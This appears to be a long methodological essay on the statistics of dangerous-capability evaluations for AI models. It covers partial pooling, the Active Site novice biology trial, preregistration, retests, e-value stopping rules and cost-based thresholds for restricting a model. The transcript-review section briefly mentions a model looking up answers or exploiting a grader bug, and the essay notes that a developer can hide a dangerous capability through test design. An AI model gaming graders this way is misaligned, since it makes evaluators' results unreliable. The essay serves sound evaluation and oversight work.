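That unusual subgroup may be the one that matters most in a dangerous capability evaluation. Suppose an AI model's true score is 5 points below the experts' in each of nineteen conditions but 30 points above theirs in the twentieth. If the measurements are typical, the normal model will estimate the spread as about 8 points and shrink the 30-point lead to about 9. The probability that the lead is above zero would still be 0.94, so an attentive evaluator would notice it.

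With 99 ordinary conditions instead of 19, the estimated spread would be 3.5 points. The condition with a true lead of 30 points would then have an estimated deficit of about 1 point, and the estimated probability that it has any lead would be 40%. Adding ordinary conditions makes the exceptional one look more like a fluke, even though its own data haven't changed. A developer could accidentally hide a dangerous capability this way by testing many ordinary conditions.

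One solution is to pool only within groups of comparable conditions. Suppose A, B, C and D were the only conditions on one topic. Their average lead is 19 points, compared with −8.9 points for the other sixteen, and the differences within each group are no larger than noise would produce. Pooling within the topic would therefore give all four a lead of about 19 points, with a standard error of 5. Even D, with a measured lead of only 8 points, would very likely have a substantial true lead.

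The evaluator must choose the groups before seeing the results. If the AI model and the people were equally good in every condition, the four highest of twenty measured leads would still average about 13 points. Grouping those four as a topic afterwards would make chance look like a strong finding.

Another solution is to use a distribution with heavier tails than the normal, which makes a few extreme true leads more plausible. The normal model shrinks every deviation by the same proportion, whereas a heavy-tailed model shrinks moderate leads strongly and extreme ones only slightly. With a Cauchy distribution of scale 5 centred on −5 points (the average of the other nineteen conditions), the estimate keeps 75% of A's deviation but only 52% of C's.

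A mixture prior expresses the same idea more directly. An evaluator could assume that 95% of conditions are ordinary, with true leads that have a standard deviation of 5 points around −5, and that 5% are unusual, with a standard deviation of 30. Condition A then has about an even chance of being unusual. Its lead is about 2 points if it is ordinary and about 26 if it is unusual. The average, 14 points, is a poor summary because the true lead is more likely to be near one of these two values than halfway between them. It would be better to report both values and collect more data on A.

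Twenty results are too few to show which assumption is right, so a sensitivity check is essential. The table gives the estimated lead in points under each assumption and, in brackets, the probability that the true lead is above zero.

| Assumption | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pooling | +29 (over 0.99) | +21 (0.98) | +18 (0.96) |
| Normal, spread treated as known | +12.7 (0.96) | +8.8 (0.89) | +7.3 (0.85) |
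| Normal, all spreads equally plausible beforehand | +12.5 (0.91) | +8.6 (0.84) | +7.1 (0.80) |
| Normal, tight prior of about 2.5 points | +0.2 (0.43) | −0.7 (0.37) | −1.0 (0.35) |
| Heavy-tailed (Cauchy) | +20.5 (0.95) | +10.2 (0.80) | +7.0 (0.72) |
| Mixture of ordinary and unusual conditions | +14.1 (0.83) | +3.2 (0.59) | +1.3 (0.52) |
| A to D grouped in advance as one topic | +19 (over 0.99) | +19 (over 0.99) | +19 (over 0.99) |

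Condition A may well still have a real lead, unless the evaluator starts by assuming that conditions hardly differ. The data count against that assumption, because equal true leads would produce a variance of 198 or more less than 1% of the time. The evidence for real leads in B and C depends much more on what the evaluator assumes.

It also depends on A. If the evaluator leaves A out, the estimated variance of the true leads halves, and the estimates for B and C fall to about +3.5 and +2.5. An evaluator can run this second check in a minute by removing each striking condition in turn and seeing how the other estimates change.

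### The Active Site trial

Partial pooling was central to the largest laboratory trial of whether AI helps novices in biology, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026). Active Site, a research non-profit, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and 76 to use only the internet. Participants worked alone for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no protocols, and had to work out which materials to request.

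Three of the five tasks (cell culture, molecular cloning and production of a harmless virus) made up the core of a process for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome, which the researchers had registered in advance, was success at all three. The other two tasks were micropipetting (accurately handling tiny volumes of liquid) and measuring a quantity of RNA.

| Outcome | Internet and AI models | Internet only | One-sided p-value |
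|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.759 |
| Micropipetting | 82% | 78% | 0.329 |
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% | 0.059 |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% | 0.752 |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% | 0.192 |
| RNA quantification | 10% | 7% | 0.290 |

On the main outcome, the group with AI models did slightly worse, with four successes against five in the other group. The ratio of success rates was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), which is compatible with either a large benefit or a large handicap. Active Site points out that one or two lucky participants could have changed the result. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

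The group with AI models did better on four of the five separate tasks. If the models made no difference and the tasks were independent, that group would still do better on at least four tasks 19% of the time. The difference came close to statistical significance only for cell culture, where participants with AI models also succeeded about six days sooner on average over the eight weeks.

Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference in cell culture was significant, with success rates of 80% and 62.5% and a p-value of 0.025. This result calls for caution because people who keep attending may differ from those who stop, so the comparison loses some of the protection of random assignment. Hong and colleagues also did not correct for multiple tests, because they considered each task a measure of a distinct skill. A Bonferroni correction for the four tasks they had named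 as secondary outcomes would require a p-value of 0.0125 or lower. Measuring distinct skills is a good reason to report each task separately, but it doesn't reduce the probability that the best of four results is due to chance.

### What pooling added to the trial

After seeing how few people had succeeded, the researchers fitted a hierarchical model to all five tasks. It partially pooled the effect of AI access across tasks and allowed for differences in skill between participants. On a typical task of this kind, people with AI access were an estimated 1.42 times as likely to succeed as people without it. The 95% credible interval for this risk ratio, which contains the true value with 95% probability if the model is right, ran from 0.74 to 2.62. The probability that AI access helped at all was about 86%.

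This is more informative than six separate tests, most of which could detect only very large effects. It suggests that, for people and models like those in the trial, a modest benefit is likely and a large one, such as a tripling of success rates, is unlikely. But the researchers chose this analysis after the fact, and it relies on the five tasks being comparable. For the core tasks, pooling changed the direction of the result, from a measured ratio of 0.79 to an estimate of 1.32. Other tasks and earlier stages of the sequence had many more successes than the full sequence, so they supplied most of the information.

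Molecular cloning may not be comparable with the other tasks. In the participants' chat logs, AI models gave useful step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but often produced wrong DNA sequences and recommended wrong materials for cloning. That is a specific reason to expect less benefit in cloning, and shrinking its estimate toward those of the other tasks could conceal the difference. Hong and colleagues' data give little basis for deciding whether to pool, because the version of their model with partial pooling across tasks predicted held-out results only slightly better than the version without it.

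The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps. For 21 of these, more people completed the step in the group with AI models than in the group without them. Active Site's summary reports 16 of 17 because it counts only the steps in the three core tasks. If each step were an independent coin toss, at least 21 of 22 would favour a group chosen in advance about one time in 180,000.

The steps are far from independent, because they are cumulative. Someone who completes the fifth step of cell culture has also completed the first four, so an early lead carries over to later steps. The same 153 people also supplied the results for all four tasks, and they could attempt virus production only after keeping cells alive in the cell culture task. If all the steps within a task always favoured the same group, there would be only four separate results, and all four would favour the AI group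 by chance in one trial out of 16. This would happen more often if people who did well on one task tended to do well on the others.

The result also depends on how the researchers defined the steps. The AI group did better at every step of the virus production task, but each group had ten successes on the task's registered halfway milestone, which required a stricter result.

Hong and colleagues also ran a better analysis, which counts each person once per task, by the furthest step they reached. The probability that AI access helped people get further ranged from 81% to 96%, depending on the task. These results support a real but modest effect on progress, with far less certainty than odds of 180,000 to one would imply.

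### Larger gains on a computer

Zhang and colleagues' study of computer-based biology tasks found much larger and more consistent gains. It had two groups of novices. Ten people without a science background answered written questions, alternating between using AI models and using only the internet. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, worked on longer coding tasks, and each had either AI models or only the internet throughout. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest task.

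Novices with AI models did better than those without on seven of the eight sets of tasks. On the Virology Capabilities Test, they scored 28%, compared with 5% for those without. On a similar test about human pathogens, the scores were 41% and 10%, and on a task of designing DNA fragments, 78% and 17%. On the eighth, a long virology task, novices with AI scored 53% and those without scored 58%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that AI helped less there because they had given every participant the key scientific paper.

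Novices with AI models were reported to be 4.16 times more accurate overall (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio, so it isn't directly comparable with the risk ratio of 1.42 in the laboratory trial. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a ratio of about 3.5, which is still well above the upper end of the laboratory trial's interval.

These gains are large and mostly in the same direction, so partial pooling would be unlikely to change the overall conclusion. But the seven favourable results aren't all independent, because the same ten people answered the written questions on six of the eight sets. With so few people, the study is better evidence that AI models can help novices with such questions than of how much the average novice would gain.

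The two studies probably measured different things. A novice can copy an AI model's correct answer into a written test, but has to keep cells alive by hand. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, which suggests that they needed to see techniques as well as read about them. Pooling the two studies' results would give a moderate average gain, probably too low for written tasks and too high for laboratory work.

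## What should be fixed before testing, and how should a surprise be retested?

Corrected tests and partial pooling both depend on choices that an evaluator could change after seeing the results. In the invented data, a false discovery limit of 10% gives one exceedance, and 25% gives three. Treating conditions A to D as one topic makes all four leads look real. These choices are sound only if the evaluator made them beforehand, and a reader can't check that without a record.

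In preregistration, the evaluator writes down what they will test, how they will analyse it and what they will conclude, and files the dated document before seeing any results. Readers can then tell a test of a stated hypothesis (confirmatory) from a pattern that someone noticed afterwards (exploratory). An exploratory finding may be just as true, but it needs a fresh test. For example, condition C's p-value of 0.036 would be moderately good evidence of a lead if a plan had named C in advance, but without such a plan it is mainly a reason to test C again.

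### What the plan should contain

Vaccaro offers a template for experiments with AI agents, most of which also suits capability evaluations. Researchers using it must specify in their plan the exact model version, the full text of every prompt, the sampling settings, the limits on tokens, time and retries, and a rule for handling refusals. If another model grades the answers, they must also specify its version and prompt. Anyone who wants to show that a finding holds across several prompts must list them all in advance and report on every one.

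Researchers using the template are also asked to report their history of pilot testing. Trying fifteen prompts before registering one is not necessarily wrong, but readers need to know about the other fourteen.

A dangerous capability evaluation needs some further entries, including the baseline group, the margin and the action that will follow each result. A specimen plan for the twenty conditions might look like this:

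| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | One named snapshot, helpful-only version, no web access |
| Primary question | Does the model lead average experts in any of the twenty listed conditions? |
| Secondary question | Does it lead on the average of all twenty? |
| Baseline group | 50 people with a relevant PhD in each condition, one attempt each |
| Elicitation budget | Up to 20 prompts, tried on separate development tasks; the best one then makes 50 attempts per condition, with two hours and a million tokens for each |
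| Exclusions | One retry after a refusal, then count it as missing and report the number; drop broken tasks for both sides, on the word of someone who has not seen the scores |
| Margin | 10 points |
| Family and analysis | All twenty conditions; one-sided tests with Benjamini-Hochberg at 20%, plus partially pooled estimates, using code lodged with the plan |
| When to retest | The condition passes the corrected test, or has at least a 30% chance of a lead above the margin |
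| Retest | 200 new attempts per side, with new tasks and new people; a one-sided 5% test in each condition |
| Stopping rule | No analysis of either round until all its attempts are complete |
| Actions | While a retest is pending, restrict access. After a significant lead, apply the stronger safeguards. If the one-sided 95% upper limit is below the margin, lift the restriction. Otherwise keep it and test further |

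Under this plan, the evaluator would retest conditions A and B, which pass the corrected test, and C, which fails it but has a 35% chance of a lead above 10 points. At the $200 per attempt that Liu and colleagues paid their experts, the human attempts for these three retests would cost $120,000, compared with $800,000 for all twenty conditions. The plan doesn't correct the retests for multiple comparisons, so if none of the three leads were real, there would be a 14% chance of falsely confirming at least one. The developer accepts that risk to miss fewer real leads.

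The plan can be short. Arnold Ventures (2025), a philanthropic funder, requires its grantees to register their statistical studies before the intervention or the analysis begins, and it generally expects plans of no more than six pages.

It can also allow for problems. Vaccaro suggests rules of the form "if the pilot shows accuracy above 90%, use harder items". The evaluator can then adapt the test, but only in ways decided beforehand.

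### Does preregistration make a difference?

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for cardiovascular disease, all funded by a US government institute. None of the 30 trials published before 2000 had been registered in advance, and 17 of them (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome. All 25 later trials had been registered in advance, and only two (8%) found such a benefit. Twelve of the 25 found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular outcome, so nearly half might have reported a success if the researchers could have chosen the main outcome after seeing the results.

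Kaplan and Irvin don't claim that registration caused the fall. Ordinary care for heart patients had also improved, which makes it harder for a new treatment to add any benefit, and the institute had become more closely involved in running its trials.

Psychology has a stricter format, the registered report. As *Practical routes to preregistration* explains, a journal reviews the plan and commits to publishing the paper, whatever the results, before the researchers collect any data. More than 300 journals now offer this format. *An Excess of Positive Results* found support for the first hypothesis in 44% of 71 registered reports and 96% of 152 ordinary papers. Fixing the plan in advance may explain only part of that difference, because registered reports also remove the journals' preference for positive results, and researchers may choose the format for ideas they are less sure of.

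*Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) excluded registered reports and found no such difference. It matched 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 others on similar topics from the same year. The average share of positive results was 69% with preregistration and 68% without. Preregistered studies had larger samples (a median of 216 against 116) and were more than twice as likely to include a power analysis. This comparison has its own weaknesses, since researchers chose for themselves whether to preregister, and the team had to count positive results somewhat differently in the two groups.

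One likely reason for the conflicting results is that many registered plans are vague. Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024), in *Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, analysed 15,992 test statistics from randomised trials in leading economics journals. They found no evidence that registration alone reduced selective analysis or selective publication, but both appeared less common in trials that had also filed a detailed analysis plan. An AI developer's public promise to "evaluate biological capabilities before release" is therefore probably worth very little without details like those in the specimen plan.

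All these studies concern researchers who mostly wanted positive results, but an AI developer may prefer negative ones. If preregistration works for AI developers, it should lead them to report more exceedances, but nobody seems to have tested whether it does.

### The Active Site registration

The Active Site laboratory trial shows how much can change even in a carefully registered study. Hong and colleagues registered the trial before participants started work, and the detailed statistical plan after the start but before the analysts knew which participants had AI access.

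They made several changes along the way. On the second day, when few people were passing the micropipetting task, they added an easier standard that let participants move on. Before anyone had submitted a sample, they cut the DNA required for the halfway milestone in cloning from 5 micrograms to 1. After the trial but before unblinding, they lowered the threshold for success in virus production by a factor of five, because participants had received too little material to reach the original one. They also replaced their planned statistical test with one better suited to very small numbers of successes.

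Each change affected both groups equally, and the researchers could not have chosen a threshold to favour one group without knowing who was in it. Hong and colleagues also state what they changed and when, so readers can judge the changes. This is a good model for amending an AI evaluation plan. Each amendment should state its date, the reason for it and which results the evaluators had already seen.

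The registration had no rule for what to do if hardly anyone succeeded, which is what happened. The pooled analysis that estimated a modest benefit was therefore post hoc, as were two subgroup analyses based on how much participants used AI models and YouTube. Other statistical models gave broadly similar pooled estimates, but a registered rule such as "if fewer than 20 people complete all three tasks, the pooled estimate becomes the main result" would have made the pooled analysis confirmatory.

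The team also collected forecasts from specialists and experienced forecasters, who expected 12% of the internet-only group and 27% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. Without those forecasts, people could easily have claimed afterwards that everybody knew laboratory work was hard. Partly for this reason, one of the trial's organisers, writing for METR, recommends preregistering predictions.

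### Objections from AI developers

Vaccaro argues that cheap experiments need preregistration more, because expense no longer limits how many versions a researcher can try. This is a reply to some researchers who think preregistration is pointless when an experiment costs a dollar and takes thirty seconds, since anyone who doubts the result can run it again. Published code lets others repeat the final version but doesn't reveal the abandoned ones. The researchers' objection is weaker still for dangerous capabilities, where the human baseline is expensive and outsiders usually can't get the tasks.

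Time is a more serious difficulty. According to METR, AI companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model's training and planning its deployment. A team of four spent more than a year on the Active Site trial, and four new frontier models came out while it was running.

Writing a plan takes little time, because a developer can reuse the same one for each model and change only the version number. It can also recruit people before the model exists, because a human score doesn't depend on the model. For example, it could collect 250 human attempts per condition, use 50 in the first round and leave the other 200 unopened for retests. A retest would then take only as long as the model's own attempts. However, any errors in the reserve would affect the comparison for every model tested against it.

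For slower studies, the METR post proposes a separate series of trials, perhaps two a year, to check whether the quick tests used at each release are still a good guide. That works only if the developer can tighten safeguards after release, which it can't do once it has published a model's weights.

A test plan that lists tasks for making a pathogen can't go in a public registry, but the developer can publish its cryptographic hash, a short string of characters computed from the file. Changing a single letter of the plan produces a different hash, so anyone who later receives the file can confirm that it is the original. Registries already record hashes of ordinary plans. For example, an entry in the AEA RCT Registry (2025), which economists use for randomised trials, gives two hashes for an uploaded plan.

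Hashes have some weaknesses that a developer should plan for:

- The registry uses MD5 and SHA-1, and researchers have shown how to create two different files with the same hash under either. SHA-256 is safer.
- An outsider could guess the contents of a short plan and check each guess against the hash, so the file should include some random text.
- A developer could lodge ten different plans and later reveal whichever one suited the results. The registry has to show how many hashes each developer has lodged for each evaluation.

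A hash also can't show that the plan is good, or that testing had not already begun. It is therefore better to give the full plan to a third party with the necessary clearance, such as a government AI institute, and to publish the hash along with everything that isn't hazardous. The number of conditions, the margin, the error rates and the actions would rarely reveal anything hazardous.

The strongest objection to preregistration is that the most important discovery may be something nobody thought to put in the plan. Developers can still look for such discoveries if they set aside part of the testing budget for open-ended exploration, log everything testers try, and label whatever they find as exploratory. Vaccaro argues that a surprising finding is more credible when researchers label it exploratory and then confirm it than when they present it as predicted all along. New statistical methods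 may also help. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) describes tests whose error rates remain valid even when auditors choose subgroups and samples as they go.

The plan should say that an exploratory result can trigger the same temporary restrictions as a planned one. Exploratory findings in most sciences can wait for confirmation, but an evaluator who unexpectedly finds a model giving accurate help with a weapon should act before the result is confirmed.

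### What to expect from a retest

When a condition stands out, the natural next step is to retest it, but the second result will usually be less impressive. Condition A led by 29 points, but partial pooling puts its true lead at about 13, so a retest on fresh items should average about 13. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. The top result was probably helped by luck, which doesn't carry over to the retest. Unusually low results should likewise rise, so Condition T, at −24, should come back at about −14.

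The largest recent replication project, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues' *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioral sciences*, found a similar fall. It retested 274 positive claims from 164 papers, and the median effect, measured as a correlation, fell from 0.25 to 0.10. About half the papers (49%) replicated, although most retests were large enough to be almost certain of detecting an effect of the original size. Tyner and colleagues expected some of the decline because they retested only positive results. Selective publication and analysis in the original papers may account for some of the rest.

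The project also compared thirteen definitions of a successful replication, which gave success rates from 29% to 75%. The highest rate came from combining the original data with the new data, which allows luck in the original result to affect the retest's outcome. An evaluator should therefore define success before the retest and base it on the new data alone.

### How large should the retest be?

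A retest of the same size has about a 38% chance of reaching significance, because the true lead is probably much smaller than the 29 points observed. If the true lead were 29 points, the chance would be about 90%. The table shows the chances for condition A under the specimen plan's rules, using the distribution of the true lead estimated by partial pooling (mean 12.7 points, standard deviation 7.0).

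| New attempts per side | Significant lead | Upper limit below the 10-point margin | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 38% | 6% | 56% |
| 200 | 70% | 10% | 20% |
| 375 | 80% | 14% | 6% |

Repeating the original test would most likely be inconclusive, and the developer might take a non-significant result to mean that the lead isn't real and consider the model cleared. Suppose the retest with 50 attempts per side gives a lead of 8 points, with a p-value of 0.21, which is not significant by the usual standard. Adding this result to the earlier evidence still raises the probability that the model is really ahead in condition A from 96% to 97%. The probability that the lead exceeds the 10-point margin falls only from 65% to 58%.

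To clear the model, the retest has to show that any lead is smaller than the margin. With 50 attempts per side, the model would have to trail by more than 6 points in the retest, and a model with no true lead would do that only about a quarter of the time. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 310 attempts per side.

### Fresh tasks and fresh people

Rerunning only the model is cheaper than retesting people too, but the result would repeat half of the original error while looking like an independent confirmation. A's 29-point lead probably includes about 16 points of luck, and on average half of that comes from people who happened to do badly. If the evaluator compares new model attempts with the old human score, the lead will average about 21 points and pass the uncorrected test 68% of the time. If people are retested too, those figures fall to 13 points and 38%.

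A retest should also use new tasks. If the first set happened to suit the model, a second run on that set will suit it too. New tasks also help to rule out leaked answers, provided their writers haven't published them.

The evaluator must also decide whether to retest the winning prompt, repeat the search that found it, or do both. Running the winning prompt on new tasks shows how well that prompt works. Repeating the search on new development tasks and scoring the prompt it finds shows what someone with the same budget could typically achieve, which is how Zhang and colleagues define a system's performance in their work on tuned prompts. For dangerous capabilities, the winning prompt matters because it already exists and could leak, but the repeated search is a better guide to what a new attacker would manage. Model attempts cost little enough that the evaluator can run both tests.

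### Stopping early

Human attempts are slow and expensive, so an evaluator will want to stop as soon as the answer is clear, but stopping this way makes an ordinary significance test produce more false positives. If the evaluator tests at the 5% level after each fifth of the data and stops at the first significant result, the chance of a false positive rises to about 13%. With ten checks, it is about 17%.

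Medical trials often deal with this by planning a few interim checks and using a stricter cut-off at each. A newer approach, based on e-values, allows any number of checks at any time. An e-value is a non-negative number calculated so that its average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) compares it to the winnings of a gambler who bets against the null hypothesis in a fair game. If the gambler starts with $1 and can't go into debt, the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 5%. So an evaluator who declares a lead only when the e-value reaches 20 has at most a 5% chance of a false positive, however often they check.

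For a retest of condition A, the evaluator could pair each model attempt with a different person's attempt at the same task, and ignore pairs in which both succeed or both fail. If the model is no better than people, it wins at most half of the remaining pairs on average. The evaluator starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it by 1.3 whenever the model wins a pair and by 0.7 whenever the person wins. The average of 1.3 and 0.7 is 1, so the stake isn't expected to grow or shrink if the two sides are equally good. After the model has 24 wins and 9 losses, the stake is 1.3^24 × 0.7^9, or about 22, and the evaluator can stop and declare that the model is ahead.

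This freedom requires more wins, since an ordinary test planned for exactly 33 such pairs would have needed only 22. The multipliers 1.3 and 0.7 suit a true lead of about 15 points and would take longer to detect a much smaller one. Even so, *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026), which applies sequential tests to AI models, concludes that the savings in time and samples often outweigh the drawbacks of repeated checks. The savings should be larger when each sample includes a person's work.

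The bet in this example can show that the model leads, but it can't show that the model doesn't lead. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) notes that tests of this kind match a classic sequential test without the rule for accepting the null hypothesis. An evaluator who wants a test that could also clear a model can use a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that are all valid at once, however much data has been collected. The evaluator stops when the interval lies wholly above zero or wholly below the margin, or when the money runs out.

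*The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (2026), which discusses how physicists avoid being fooled when they search many places for a new particle, points out that e-values solve the problem of repeated looks but not the separate problem of multiple conditions. To keep the overall false positive rate at 5% across three retested conditions, the evaluator would need an e-value of 60 in each. To keep it at 5% across all twenty conditions, the evaluator would need 400 in each.

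### Related conditions, later models and transcripts

A real skill usually carries over to similar test conditions. If a model outperforms experts at designing DNA fragments with one software tool, it should do fairly well with a similar tool, or with instructions in another language. Before testing such conditions, the evaluator can write down which ones should also show a lead. If none of them does, the original lead is more likely to be luck or a quirk of the test, although a narrow skill can still be dangerous if it covers a hard step.

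Retesting a few randomly chosen conditions that showed no exceedance is also worthwhile, because the first round misses many real leads. A developer who retests only the exceedances can correct false alarms but won't find the leads that the first round missed.

Testing the next version of the model provides another check, since a real lead should usually persist or grow. This also requires a new human score. Suppose neither the current model nor its successor has a real lead in condition A, but the current model scored 29 points above the humans. The successor would still have about a 41% chance of a nominal exceedance against the same 50 human attempts.

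These checks all use scores, which don't show how the model got them. To find out, someone has to read the transcripts, the full records of what the model wrote and did. They may find that the model looked up the answer, exploited a bug in the grader, or failed only because a tool crashed. Transcripts can also help explain a disappointing result, as the chat logs did for cloning in the Active Site trial. Vaccaro recommends keeping complete logs because a company may change how a model behaves without changing its name, so rerunning the test later may not reproduce what happened.

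Condition A has only 50 model transcripts, few enough to read them all. If the model looked up the answer in five of them, that could account for 10 points of its lead, and a reviewer who read only ten at random would have a 31% chance of missing all five. Reviewers should read failures as carefully as successes, ideally without knowing which conditions stood out. Otherwise they will tend to find innocent explanations only for the results they hoped to dismiss.

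## How strong must the evidence be before a developer acts?

While a retest of condition A is running, the developer has to decide what to do with the model. The usual 5% significance level isn't enough to base this decision on, because it ignores how bad each kind of mistake would be. The decision also depends on the probability that the danger is real, which partial pooling can estimate if its assumptions hold.

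### Setting the bar by the costs

Let p be the probability of danger, C the cost of a needless response and L the cost of a missed danger. If the developer acts, its expected loss is (1 − p) × C. If it does nothing, its expected loss is p × L. It should therefore act when p × L is larger than (1 − p) × C, which is the same as

p > C/(C + L)

If missing a real danger would do 20 times as much harm as responding needlessly, a developer should act once the probability that the danger is real exceeds 1/21, or about 5%. The harm from a missed danger should include only what the response would prevent. If the safeguards would stop only half of it, the ratio falls to 10 to 1 and the threshold rises to 1/11, or about 9%.

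Doctors have used this rule for decades to decide whether to treat a disease they aren't sure a patient has. In the examples from *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, a doctor may treat malaria even when it isn't very probable, because it can kill quickly, but will want near certainty before starting chemotherapy. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) applies the same rule to cybersecurity alerts, and also escalates very uncertain alerts that fall just below the threshold.

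People tend to set a much higher threshold than the formula gives. de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023), in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, reviewed five studies of when doctors should treat suspected tuberculosis. Thresholds calculated from the harms and benefits were mostly a 2% to 3% chance of disease, but most doctors said they wouldn't treat below 20% to 50%. Doctors may set higher thresholds because they give more weight to a death caused by needless treatment than to one from untreated disease. An AI developer has a further reason to set the threshold too high, since it bears most of the burden of a needless response while the public would bear most of the harm from a missed danger.

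### Why a lead above zero is the wrong trigger

Suppose the developer treats any true lead over the human baseline as dangerous and considers missing a real danger 20 times as bad as acting needlessly. With the partially pooled estimates, the rule would trigger in 18 of the 20 conditions, all except S and T. It would trigger even in condition R, where the model scored 18 points below the human baseline, because the model still has about a 7% chance of truly being ahead.

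The formula is correct, but the developer has applied it to the wrong event. A model that leads experts by 1 point is hardly more dangerous than one that trails them by 1 point, so missing a 1-point lead doesn't cause the loss L. The developer should instead use the probability that the lead exceeds the margin, the smallest lead that would matter for risk.

| Cost of a missed danger relative to a needless response | Bar for acting | Conditions over the bar if any lead is dangerous | Conditions over the bar with a 10-point margin |
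|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 50% | 5 | 1 |
| 5 to 1 | 17% | 13 | 3 |
| 20 to 1 | 4.8% | 18 | 7 |
| 100 to 1 | 1% | 20 | 13 |

Choosing the margin requires a judgement about the threat that can't be derived from test scores. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) advises evaluators to work out the level at which a capability becomes dangerous and makes an attack more likely. One of its examples is a model that can write malicious code and move through a computer network with a high probability of evading standard security software. That level isn't defined relative to human scores, but an evaluator can convert such a level into a margin. If an attack needs a 60% success rate and experts reach 50%, the margin is 10 percentage points.

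A margin is still a simplification, because it treats a lead of 11 points as fully dangerous and one of 9 points as harmless. The rule also assumes that L is the same in every condition. *The threshold model revisited* distinguishes cases in which losses and probabilities are independent from cases in which they aren't, and AI evaluations are probably the second kind. If the true lead is above 10 points, it averages about 17 in condition A but only about 13 in condition E. A missed danger in A would therefore probably do more harm, as well as being more likely.

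### Cheap follow-up deserves a lower bar

A developer can also test again before deciding. In the tuberculosis literature, testing is useful when the probability of disease lies between two thresholds. Below the test threshold, the disease is so unlikely that even a positive result wouldn't justify treatment. Above the test-treatment threshold, it is so likely that even a negative result wouldn't justify withholding treatment. In one study of patients with HIV, the doctors' answers implied that they would treat a stable hospital patient for tuberculosis only above a probability of about 80%, but that the test was worth doing from 8%. For an unstable patient, the figures were 3.4% and 0.08%.

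The same calculation can show when retesting a model is worthwhile. Suppose the model either has a true lead of 20 points, which counts as dangerous, or no lead, and that missing a danger costs 20 times as much as a needless response. A retest with 200 attempts per side would detect a true lead 99% of the time and raise a false alarm 5% of the time when there was none. If retesting were free, it would be worthwhile whenever the probability of danger was between about 0.25% and 84%. If it cost $40,000 and a needless response cost $1 million, the minimum probability would rise to about 0.5%, still only about a tenth of the probability needed to justify acting without a retest.

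A small retest is much less useful. With 50 attempts per side, it would miss a 20-point lead 36% of the time, and the upper bar would fall from 84% to 12%. If the probability of danger was already above 12%, as it would be for A, B, C and probably D, the developer should act whatever the small retest showed.

The specimen plan retests a condition only if it passes the corrected test or has at least a 30% chance of a lead above the margin. This rule is therefore too strict for a developer that accepts the 20-to-1 ratio. The chances of such a lead are 14%, 10%, 7% and 5% for conditions D, E, F and G. All four chances are above the threshold for acting, so they are well above the threshold for a retest.

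### Danger somewhere in the table

The probability that the true lead exceeds the 10-point margin is about 65% in condition A, 43% in B and 35% in C. But the probability that at least one of the twenty true leads exceeds the margin is about 92%. The evaluator calculates this by multiplying the twenty probabilities that each lead is below the margin, which gives about 8%, and subtracting the result from 100%.

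The relevant probability depends on which response the developer is considering. For a decision about restricting the whole model, it is the 92%, and restriction would be justified unless a needless restriction did more than eleven times as much harm as a missed danger. To decide where to put a filter that blocks one topic, the developer needs the probability for each condition. A filter that worked perfectly on A would still leave a 78% chance of a lead above the margin in another condition. Perfect filters on A, B and C would leave a 41% chance.

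However, the 92% depends heavily on the assumption that the true leads follow a normal distribution with a known mean and spread. An evaluator who knew only the estimated mean (−3.3 points) and spread (about 10) would already put the probability at 85%. The large leads in A, B and C raise that figure only a little. Most of the probability comes from the assumption that true leads vary a lot between conditions, so that at least one of the twenty is likely to be large.

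The probability that at least one lead exceeds the margin is about 2% if the spread is at the low end of its plausible range (4 points) and over 99% if it is at the high end (18 points). If all spreads are equally plausible beforehand, the probability averages about 80%. Raising the margin from 10 to 20 points reduces the original 92% to about 24%. A developer could use these data to argue that at least one lead probably exceeds the margin, but shouldn't rely on the exact probability.

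### One ability or every step of a chain

A single ability is enough to cause some harms. A model that can find and exploit flaws in widely used software could do serious damage even if it were poor at everything else. Other harms require several steps to all succeed. Someone who wants to carry out a biological attack has to obtain the materials, produce the agent and release it, and expert help with only one of these steps may achieve nothing.

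Suppose that A, B and C test three abilities, and that a lead above 10 points means the model can supply the ability. If any one of them is enough to cause harm, the probability of danger is about 87%. If all three are necessary, the probability is 0.65 × 0.43 × 0.35, or about 10%. That is still above the 5% bar, but adding condition J as a fourth step would reduce it to about 0.2%.

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the true leads are independent. This assumption matters much more for chains than for single abilities. If the evaluator had grouped A to D in advance as one topic with a common lead of about 19 points, the leads would probably all be above the margin, and the probability for the three-step chain would be about 96% instead of 10%.

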